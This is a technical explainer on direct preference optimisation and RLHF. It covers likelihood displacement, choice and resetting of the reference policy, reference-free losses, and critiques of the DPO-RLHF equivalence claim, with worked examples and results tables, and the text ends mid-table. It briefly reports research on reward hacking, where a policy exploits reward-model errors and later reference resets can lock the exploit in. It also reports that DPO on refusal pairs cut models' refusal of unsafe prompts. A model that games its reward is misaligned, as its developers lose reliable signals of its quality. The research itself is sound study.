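Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation with two unknowns, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. In their example, the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.01, β is 1, and the target preference is 10 to 1. The loss then requires the preferred answer to be 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, as do 0.001 and 0.00005 (the paper misprints the last figure as 0.0002). Both answers are more likely than under the reference in the first solution and less likely in the second. The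 two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, but they can keep falling towards zero indefinitely.

Some fall in log-probability is unavoidable under any method that changes the policy, because the log-ratio averaged over answers drawn from the reference equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative for every policy that differs from the reference. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this average is −0.33 even at the optimal policy for β = 1. The second answer is usually preferred to the first but still loses a little probability, because the third answer is better than both.

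A fall in an answer's probability can also correct an earlier overshoot. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that a small DPO step raises an answer's probability only when its true win rate is higher than the current implicit reward predicts.

These reasons do not account for every large fall. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the rest of the freedom to a hidden regulariser. They rewrite the DPO loss, without changing its gradient, as the sum of two terms:

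- The first uses the labels. It raises the log-probability of answers that win more than half their comparisons and lowers that of the others.
- The second ignores the labels and penalises any difference between the implicit rewards of two answers.

If the second term covered every pair of possible answers, it would be zero only for the reference policy. In practice, DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where shifting both answers' log-probabilities by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

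Their method, proximalized preference optimisation (PRO), restores the missing comparisons without sampling. It treats all the answers outside the dataset as one combined answer, whose probability is 1 minus the total for the labelled answers. In the opening example, the combined answer is the third one, and the policy (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) no longer has the same loss as the reference. As they trained Pythia 6.9B on a dialogue dataset, answers became much longer and the win rate dropped substantially with DPO, while both stayed roughly constant with PRO. Because PRO combines the answers outside the dataset, it anchors the labelled answers but lets probability move freely among the others, which together have nearly all of it in a real language model.

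Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, reach a similar conclusion from the RLHF side. They replace the KL penalty with a sum over only the answers in the dataset and show that the altered objective produces exactly the same DPO loss. For a labelled answer with ratio t = π/π_ref, the term in this partial sum is π_ref · t · log t, which is smallest at t = 1/e. The full KL covers every answer, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, they cannot all shrink to that ratio. In the partial sum, the labelled answers can shrink because the lost probability can move to unseen answers without adding to the penalty. They prove that if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward, the altered objective's optimum gives each labelled answer at most 37% of its reference probability. Since the DPO loss is the same for both objectives,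 it does not favour the intended one, but this does not prove that training will reach the altered optimum.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the summarisation data for four epochs. With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. The DPO model's win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one epoch and 34.7% after four. Their alternative, SquaredPO, in effect raises β for an answer as its probability falls. With SquaredPO, only 4.21% of the preferred answers that lost probability at first kept losing it, and the win rate was still 51.0% after four epochs. Preferred answers lost probability under both methods, but much less under SquaredPO.

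### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

The first experiments removed most of the usual complications by training on one prompt at a time, with single-word answers to whether the model agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as "yes" without the capital.

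Training a language model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely because of how the model scores tokens. It scores each token by taking the dot product of its internal state with a vector for that token. The training moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and this subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors share, including most of their negative meaning.

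Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". Moving the state by the difference between the first two, (1, 1), changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens by 2, as the loss requires. But if the three probabilities started at 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, "No" falls to 0.24 and "Yes" rises to 0.76.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal states along the preferred answer and H_l the sum along the rejected one. Then

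CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w.

A high score means that the model represents the two answers in a pair similarly. Three models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers lost more probability as the scores rose, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores.

Pal and colleagues (2024) had earlier attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one text into the other. If two solutions to a mathematics problem begin with the same 40 tokens, for example, those tokens contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss, so nothing in that pair keeps them likely. In Razin and colleagues' tests, however, edit distance did not predict which pairs caused displacement. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), Pal and colleagues and several other groups found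 that DPO tends to weaken models' mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is a plausible cause because few of the possible answers to such problems are correct, so probability lost by a correct answer is likely to go to wrong ones.

The most worrying result concerns safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from the model being trained and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Because the models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. On the training prompts, DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on test prompts were similar. This happened even though the pairs came from the model itself, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend.

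An RLHF run would have sampled the new, compliant answers as they became common, and a reward model that could detect refusals would have given those answers low scores. DPO used only the original pairs, most of which were unrelated to compliance.

In these experiments, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores fixed the problem and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but improved refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the fall in preferred answers' probability.

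Other work traces the problem to the rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already improbable answer shifts probability towards the model's most likely output. Rejected answers from another model are often improbable, which would help explain why DPO tends to work better on a model's own samples. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments show that DPO can still fail on such samples when the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing.

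Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers dropped sharply.

### When the fall is useful

If the best answer is missing from the dataset, training a good policy means moving probability away from the answers that are present. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can do this correctly when answers share features that determine their reward.

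Suppose three answers have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The true reward weights the first feature by 1 and the second by 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The printed proof swaps the two weights, which would make the first answer the best, and the example would fail.) The data compare only the first two answers. A model whose implicit reward is linear in the features learns from these comparisons that the second feature is better, so it gives the third answer the highest reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.0001, 0.011, 0.989). This policy has a higher expected reward than the reference, even though both answers in the dataset, including the preferred one, have lost nearly all their probability.

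Here the data needs to cover the features rather than every answer. The dataset never includes the third answer, but its features vary enough to predict that answer's reward. Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 answers and 16 features, using comparisons among only 50 of the answers. Under both DPO and an online method with a separate reward model, the preferred answers in the data lost probability, while the best answer, which was not in the data, gained probability.

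The next experiment removed the shared features and used 500 unrelated answers, with comparisons among only half of them. DPO still raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

Language models fall somewhere between these simulations. They generalise from one answer to another, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that pushing rejected answers down may contribute to DPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning on new inputs. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement may often be harmless there. But the features a network shares between answers need not be the ones that determine quality. In the refusal experiments, training on comparisons between two refusals led the model to comply with unsafe requests.

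## Choosing, updating or dropping the reference policy

In the standard account, one supervised fine-tuned model has four roles. Training starts from it, it generates the answers that people compare, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it. In DPO it also sets the zero point of the implicit reward, which is zero for any answer that the policy and the reference give the same probability. A developer can use different models for these roles, and the effects of doing so differ between RLHF and DPO.

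| Job | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Sets where the search begins, and the penalty can correct it | Also affects how the policy treats answers outside the dataset |
| Source of the answer pairs | Affects where the reward model is accurate | Determines which answers the loss compares |
| Anchor of the penalty | Scores every new sample | No separate penalty |
| Zero point of the implicit reward | Not needed | Supplies two log-probabilities per pair |

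In the previous section's opening example, the reference gives three answers probabilities of 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and labellers are evenly split between the first two. Suppose training starts from the policy (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead of the reference. If the reward model scores all three answers equally, the RLHF penalty pushes the third answer's probability from 40% back towards 0.1%, while DPO leaves it at 40%. DPO therefore depends partly on its starting point to keep the policy near the reference, whereas RLHF uses the penalty for this.

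Starting DPO from a model other than the reference also changes how much it learns from each pair. Normally every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. With β = 0.1, if the starting model favours the preferred answer by 20 nats more than the reference does, the pair begins with a weight of 0.12, as if the model had already mostly learned it. If the starting model favours it by 20 nats less, the weight is 0.88.

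### When another model wrote the answers

Public datasets often separate the source of the pairs from the other three jobs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) describes a common example, UltraFeedback. Several language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored four of the answers. The version used for DPO takes the highest-scoring answer as preferred and picks the rejected one at random from the other three.

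Rafailov and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the starting model and reference on the preferred answers, which makes those answers reasonably likely before DPO begins. This does not recover the model that wrote the pairs, because the fine-tuning uses only the preferred answer from each pair.

Suppose the unknown model gave answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A in 75% of comparisons between them. A model fine-tuned on the preferred answers gives A three times as often as B. Using this model as the reference counts the same preferences twice, because DPO with β = 1 triples the ratio again, and the trained model gives A 90% of the time. With the unknown model as the reference, it would give A 75% of the time.

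Fine-tuning also adds no new comparisons, so if the trained policy tends to give answers unlike any in the dataset, the DPO loss still has no labels for them. When several models wrote the data, there is no single original reference to recover.

RLHF has a similar problem with its reward model. The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, but this works only if the labelled answers resemble the reference policy's. If the labelled answers came from much stronger or weaker models, the reward model may score the reference's answers inaccurately, and a larger β won't fix that.

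A developer can instead generate new pairs. In one set of experiments in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues sampled eight answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were about to train. A ranking model chose the best and worst answers. One model then does all four jobs again, but the labels are only as good as the ranking model.

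### Tuning β around the usual reference

Liu and colleagues tested how closely DPO should keep a model to the reference when the fine-tuned model is both the starting point for training and the reference, but did not generate the preference pairs. They trained two models on UltraFeedback, one based on Mistral-7B and the other on Tulu-2-7B, and measured their length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

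| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate |

The best β values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used with these models. But halving β from its best value took Tulu-2-7B below its score before DPO, and halving it again made its output degenerate. The dip for Mistral-7B at 0.05 suggests that differences of about a point may be noise, so the exact best value for each model is uncertain. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, showed a similar pattern, with its best score at 0.02 and degenerate output at 0.001.

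Lower values of β made the policy rank answers better. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 43.5% of validation pairs. That share rose to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005, but the benchmark score had already fallen by the time β reached 0.005.

The damage seems to come from a small number of tokens. At low β, the average log-probability of some tokens dropped by as much as 10 nats, making them about 22,000 times less likely. The token that ends an answer had the largest drop, and answers became longer. DPO's log-ratio covers the whole answer, so it can look moderate even when the probabilities of a few tokens have changed drastically.

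### Does a stronger reference help?

The reference can be a different model from the one DPO starts from. Liu and colleagues trained the same two starting models with two stronger models as references, again choosing the best β for each combination.

| Reference | Reference's own score | Mistral-7B after DPO | Tulu-2-7B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 7.57 or 8.50 | 16.25 | 10.46 |
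| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped in two of the four combinations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model being trained, since Mistral-7B did best with another Mistral model and Tulu-2-7B, which is based on Llama 2, did best with a Llama model. Four combinations are not much evidence, and the gain for Tulu-2-7B was only 0.7 points.

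In both successful cases the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times larger than with the usual reference. The form of the DPO loss may explain this. If 75% of labellers prefer one answer and β = 1, the fitted policy favours that answer by only 1.1 nats more than the reference does. So when the reference is a different model, the policy mostly learns to copy the reference's log-probability gap between the two answers, which is a form of distillation. The best Mistral result, 20.25, was still slightly below the score of the reference, a model of the same size that was already available.

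Llama-3-70B-Instruct could serve as a reference for Tulu-2-7B even though the two models tokenise text differently, because DPO needs only the log-probability of each complete answer. The usual RLHF penalty compares the two models token by token, so it needs a shared vocabulary.

### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues let the reference follow the policy during training. Their method, Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), has two forms. A soft update mixes the parameters of the two models after every training step:

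θ_ref ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ_ref

A hard update copies the policy into the reference once every τ steps.

Their reason is that as the gap in implicit reward grows, the DPO weight shrinks and the loss becomes flatter. They hypothesise that if training has started to lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair, the flatter loss makes the fall hard to reverse. Copying the policy into the reference sets every implicit reward to zero and every weight back to 0.5, so the pairs strongly influence the policy again.

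Resetting the reference also changes the problem that DPO solves. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer A to B and β = 0.1. A complete fit raises A's log-ratio above B's by 11. If the developer then resets the reference to the fitted policy and fits the same labels again, the gap grows by another 11. Measured against the original reference, the total gap of 22 corresponds to a 90% preference for A, rather than the 75% in the labels. In this idealised case, n complete fits give the same policy as a single fit with β/n.

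Real training does not complete each fit, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β in DPO was not enough to match TR-DPO. They trained Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset with various values of β, and GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and TR-DPO had similar ratings when the KL divergence from the original model was small. At larger divergences, TR-DPO had higher ratings than DPO for the same KL. TR-DPO also lowered the probability of both answers in the training pairs by less than DPO did, which suggests that less probability had moved to answers outside the dataset.

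On general chat, updating the reference policy produced large gains for a Llama-3-8B base model that the experimenters had fine-tuned themselves. Its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with standard DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. With IPO, the score rose from 14.4% to 29.5% with soft updates and 28.1% with hard updates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained less, rising from 40.3% with standard DPO to 43.5% with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates. The DPO and IPO scores without updates came from an earlier paper with the same set-up, so differences between the two groups' training runs may account for part of the gap.

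Results on narrower tasks were mixed. With Pythia 6.9B, soft updates did worse than ordinary DPO on both dialogue and summarisation. With the 2.8B model, hard updates every 512 steps won 47.4% of 500 summary comparisons and lost 42.0%. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant under a Fisher test, but by a simple sign test on the same wins and losses, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. One pass over the summarisation dataset takes about 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, near the end of training.

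Gorbatovski and colleagues found that training became unstable with α = 0.9, or with hard updates to the reference more often than every 16 steps. This may be because the reference then stays so close to the policy that implicit rewards never grow and every example's weight in the gradient remains near 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO with a constant weight could make a model degenerate. Even at α = 0.6, the original parameters make up only 1% of the reference after five steps.

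If the reference changes during training, the developer can no longer compute its log-probabilities once and store them, although training time rose by only 3–4% compared with DPO runs that also kept the reference loaded. Implicit rewards from before and after an update are also not comparable, because they have different zero points. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which applies DPO in several stages, uses each stage's starting model as the reference for training but the original base model as the reference for all evaluations, so the reward margins stay on one scale.

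### Resetting the reference in reinforcement learning

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes unusually long reinforcement learning runs for reasoning models, found that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. To counter this, it periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and restarts the optimiser.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, work out where repeated resets lead. If each round of training reaches its exact optimum before the next reset, the policy after n rounds is

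π_n(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(n · r(x, y) / β),

where π_base is the original model. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β = 1, the best answer rises from 20% to 53% after one round, 80% after two and 93% after three. After ten rounds the policy is the same as the optimum for β = 0.1 with a fixed reference. Each round may stay close to the last, but the distance from the original model keeps growing. If reward scores lie between −R′ and R′, the limit on the KL from that model rises from 2R′/β to 2R′n/β.

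If a smaller β has the same optimum, resets can help only by making that optimum easier to reach. Huang and colleagues show how training with a fixed reference can get stuck. Suppose a policy gives a good answer (reward 0.9) 70% of the time, the best answer (reward 1) 5% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) the other 25%. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer, a gradient step changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. With a step size of 1, the score of the good answer rises by 0.154 and that of the best answer by only 0.016, because the best answer is rare. The average reward rises from 0.68 to 0.73, but the probability of the best answer falls from 5% to 4.7%.

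Huang and colleagues call a severe fall of this kind coverage collapse. They construct a case in which the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training with a fixed reference still takes exponentially many steps to approach the maximum reward. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. To allow a near-optimal policy, β must be small, and a small penalty pulls the policy back only after the best answer has become extremely rare. With resets, β can stay large because no single round has to move the policy far from its reference. Their guarantees cover simplified versions of PPO and GRPO in which rewards are a linear function of fixed features, so they explain why resets might help, but not how large the benefit is for real language models.

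*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two RLHF methods that have the same optimum if every round converges. One resets the reference policy after each round, and the other keeps the original reference but divides β by the round number. Dividing β clearly improved on a fixed β but did not match the resets. The paper's proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near answers that the reward model scored accurately in the previous round. In a summarisation test with Pythia 1B, taking more steps between resets also improved the trade-off between quality and KL.

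That explanation holds only if every round ends in a region where the reward model is still accurate. If one round exploits an error in the reward model, the next round uses the resulting policy as its reference, and the KL penalty then discourages the policy from unlearning the exploit. With a fixed reference, the penalty would keep pulling the policy back towards that reference. The risk is smaller when an automatic checker supplies the reward.

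### Training without a reference

Removing the reference from the DPO loss leaves

−log σ(β · log π(y_w|x) − β · log π(y_l|x)).

Liu and colleagues prove that this loss corresponds to a different objective, E[r(x, y)] + β · H(π), which rewards entropy instead of closeness to a model. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over all possible answers, so under the best policy a fluent sentence and a string of random characters are equally likely if they have the same reward. The objective encodes no knowledge of language, so the trained model's fluency has to come from the model it started as.

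In their test on Mistral-7B, this loss scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO with its best β, and the answers were about twice as long. The loss worked best with β = 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra entropy helps prevent degeneration. Another possible reason is that, at that β, a pair's weight in the gradient falls below 1% once the preferred answer is more probable by 0.05 nats, so training stops widening the gap almost immediately.

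Practical methods without a reference add something in its place. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, divides each log-probability by the length of the answer:

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −200, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −120. The rejected answer's raw log-probability is higher by 80, mainly because the answer is shorter. Per token, the preferred answer has the higher average, −1.0 compared with −1.2. DPO handles length through the reference policy. If the reference's log-probabilities are −205 for the preferred answer and −118 for the rejected one, the log-ratios are 5 and −2, and most of the effect of length cancels.

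ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in the same year, compares the odds of the two answers and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred one. Minimising this term brings the policy closer to the distribution of preferred answers, so these answers anchor the policy in place of a reference policy.

Unlike DPO, neither method guarantees that its ideal solution is the best policy under a KL penalty towards a chosen model. SimPO also loses the link to the entropy objective, because the proof of that link uses the log-probability of the whole answer, not its average per token. In both methods, β no longer controls how strongly training penalises moving away from a particular model. However, training needs no second model in memory and no stored log-probabilities.

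The evidence on which approach works better is divided. Liu and colleagues found that DPO with a well-chosen β beat ORPO, which had a published score of 14.7 in a comparable setting. An earlier DPO model with β = 0.1 had scored 13.42, so the ranking depended on tuning. They did not train a model with SimPO.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, compared fixed, moving and absent references on UltraFeedback. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

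| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, fine-tuned | 22.6 | 24.9 | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1 | 36.5 | 38.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B base, fine-tuned | 24.3 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 46.7 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

SimPO and TR-DPO both beat DPO in every row. SimPO was ahead of TR-DPO on the Mistral models and slightly behind on the Llama models. The search for DPO's best β included 0.01, the value that worked best for Mistral-7B in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so an overly large β is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A plausible reading of the two studies is that removing the reference is harmful by itself, but length normalisation and a margin can more than compensate on this benchmark. The win rates do not measure how far each policy moved from its starting point.

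Yuan and colleagues' own method, Hybrid-DPO, ignores the reference on pairs where the reference favours the rejected answer. (They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' HyPO.) In these runs its reference was a model already trained with SimPO. With the usual fine-tuned reference, the two Llama results fell to 29.3% and 45.3%, just below SimPO's. Its lead over SimPO on this measure therefore depended on using a SimPO-trained reference.

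### Several references at once

A developer may also want to keep the policy close to several models, for example one that is good at dialogue and another that is good at code. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution when the penalty is a weighted average of the reverse KL to each model. The solution is the same as with a single reference policy, the weighted geometric mean of the models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1.

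If two equally weighted references give an answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.00002, the geometric mean is 0.002 before rescaling. An answer therefore needs a nonzero probability under every reference to remain possible. Under forward KL, the combined reference is the ordinary average, here about 0.1, so a nonzero probability under one reference is enough.

The geometric mean is easy to use in DPO because its logarithm is the weighted average of the references' log-probabilities, and the rescaling factor cancels because it depends only on the prompt. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) instead describes a multi-reference loss that is a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, one for each reference. The two approaches generally have different solutions when the references disagree about a pair, and only the geometric mean matches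 the averaged reverse-KL penalty exactly.

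## Objections to the claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent

The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent means that they have the same optimal policy when the premises of the derivation hold. One objection adds the premise that the optimal policy must give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. The proof behind this premise contains an error, though it draws attention to a weakness that DPO and RLHF share. Another objection is that one of the derivation's existing premises fails in practice, because no real network can represent every distribution over answers. This objection is sound, and it can favour either method depending on the case.

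### A reference that ranks the worse answer higher

Take two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and suppose that people usually prefer A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* measures how a policy ranks them by the gap

δ = log π(A|x) − log π(B|x).

A negative δ means that the policy gives B more often than A. The log-ratios in earlier sections measured how far training had moved each answer, whereas δ compares the two probabilities as they stand. The argument against equivalence runs as follows:

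1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A has a higher reward than B.
2. The best policy for the shared objective has δ* = δ_ref + (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β.
3. If δ_ref is negative enough, δ* is negative too, so the RLHF optimum still favours B.
4. The DPO loss always falls as δ rises, so on such a pair DPO has a different optimum from RLHF.

Suppose δ_ref is −3, which makes B about 20 times as likely as A under the reference policy. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's and β is 0.5, the RLHF optimum adds 1/0.5 = 2 to δ_ref, so δ is −1. B is then still about 2.7 times as likely as A, although people prefer A.

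The first three steps are correct, but the fourth is true only of labels that favour A. With a reward gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 27% of labels favour B, and the loss on those labels rises with δ. With unlimited data, the DPO loss on this pair is the weighted average in the last column:

| δ | Loss on labels for A | Loss on labels for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (the reference) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.693 |
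| −1 (the RLHF optimum) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.582 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.605 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.665 |

The average is lowest at δ = −1, which is also the RLHF optimum. A policy that ranked A above B would have a higher DPO loss.

The error is in the paper's appendix. The proof starts from the RLHF optimum and calculates that raising δ a little lowers the DPO loss, but it counts only the labels for A. Moving δ from −1 to 0 lowers the loss on those labels by 0.11 but raises the loss on the labels for B by 0.39, and the average loss rises by 0.02. This step of the proof also never uses the fact that δ* is negative. If it were valid, DPO and RLHF would also differ on pairs that the reference ranks correctly, which contradicts the other half of the same theorem. Elsewhere, the appendix gives the same formula for DPO's optimum as for RLHF's.

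When a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as δ rises, and one could cite this in defence of the proof. But this is the problem of one-sided labels that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues described, and it arises however the reference policy ranks the answers.

The paper's other argument is that DPO can get stuck with δ between δ_ref and zero, because the weight on a pair shrinks as δ rises. In the example, the weight on a label for A falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 when δ reaches zero. The shrinking weight does slow the reordering of badly ranked pairs, but in the example δ ought to stop at −1, where the updates from labels for A and labels for B cancel.

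### What both methods inherit

The paper concedes much of this in its appendices. One states that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ*. Another acknowledges that RLHF would also end with a policy that favours B, and calls this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The paper's remaining objection is that a developer using RLHF can diagnose the problem and then lower β or improve the reward model, whereas DPO's loss curve does not reveal it.

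Lowering β also works in DPO. With β = 0.25, the optimum in the example moves to δ = 1 for both methods. A developer can also count the wrongly ranked pairs using the log-probabilities that DPO already computes. RLHF's optimum in step 2 is just as relative to the reference as DPO's, although the paper contrasts RLHF's "absolute" alignment with DPO's "relative" advantage.

A KL penalty can still preserve a bad ranking in either method. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the paper reports that 45.5% of preference pairs had a δ_ref too negative for the reward to overcome. Even a policy at the exact RLHF optimum would therefore rank only 54.5% of the pairs correctly.

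This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means a gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that small means the higher-reward response is preferred only 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably on a smaller scale than the model assumes. If δ_ref followed a normal distribution, a reward gap of 1 on every pair would reduce the share to about 37%, which is still large.

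A negative δ is less clearly a fault. Longer answers tend to be less probable, so a careful explanation will often have a lower probability than a wrong one-line answer. Differences in length could account for much of the 47-nat standard deviation of δ_ref in these measurements. Better ranking also does not guarantee better answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Mistral-7B, the lowest β gave the best ranking but not the best benchmark score.

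### Constrained preference optimisation

A developer who does want every preferred answer to be the more probable one has to overrule the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ times the average δ over the dataset's pairs to the shared objective. After an approximation, this leads to the DPO loss with a margin m:

−log σ(β · (δ − δ_ref) − m), where m = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

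If A and B are the only possible answers in the earlier example, the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.047 and 0.953. Any γ above about 0.023 then moves the optimum past zero, and A becomes the more likely answer. The resulting policy is no longer the best one under the original KL penalty. CPO replaces the objective that DPO and RLHF share and does not restore an equivalence that DPO had lost.

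The formula is hard to apply literally to long answers. If an answer has a log-probability of −200, then 1/π_ref is about 10⁸⁷, and the margin would be far larger than anything else in the loss. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so the code presumably rescaled these probabilities.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% when trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the scores were 32.6% for CPO and 28.9% for DPO. Yuan and colleagues reported an AlpacaEval 2 figure of 40.9% for DPO from the same starting model, so the DPO baseline in the first comparison may have been poorly tuned.

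A more direct test used deliberately bad references. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest with the damaged model as both starting point and reference. DPO's win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. This is good evidence that overriding a bad reference can help, but it does not test the theorem. That would require an RLHF run from the same damaged references to see whether RLHF recovers where DPO does not.

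A further comparison casts doubt on the paper's explanation of why CPO works. The paper attributes DPO's failures to negative targets. One baseline removed these by replacing every negative δ_ref with zero before computing the DPO loss. Its win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge, so most of CPO's lead over this baseline must come from something other than removing negative targets.

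### When no setting of the network gives the best policy

DPO's derivation assumes that some setting of the policy's parameters produces π*. Gopalan and colleagues built a small example of what can go wrong when none does. Three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

π(A) : π(B) : π(C) = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising θ favours A, and lowering it favours B. C's probability always lies between the other two, so no value of θ can produce the correct order of B, then A, then C.

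Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between A and C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO fits this by setting βθ to 1. With β = 1, θ is 1, which doubles the probability of A and cuts the probability of B, the best answer, from 33% to 9%. The expected reward falls from 2 to 1.85, so training has made the policy worse than the reference. This happens even with unlimited data, accurate labels and perfect optimisation.

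RLHF avoids the failure if its reward model is accurate. The same one-parameter policy can then earn a higher expected reward by favouring B. It could not end with a lower expected reward than the reference, because the reference pays no KL penalty. The table gives the results for β = 1:

| Training | θ | π(A), π(B), π(C) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 |
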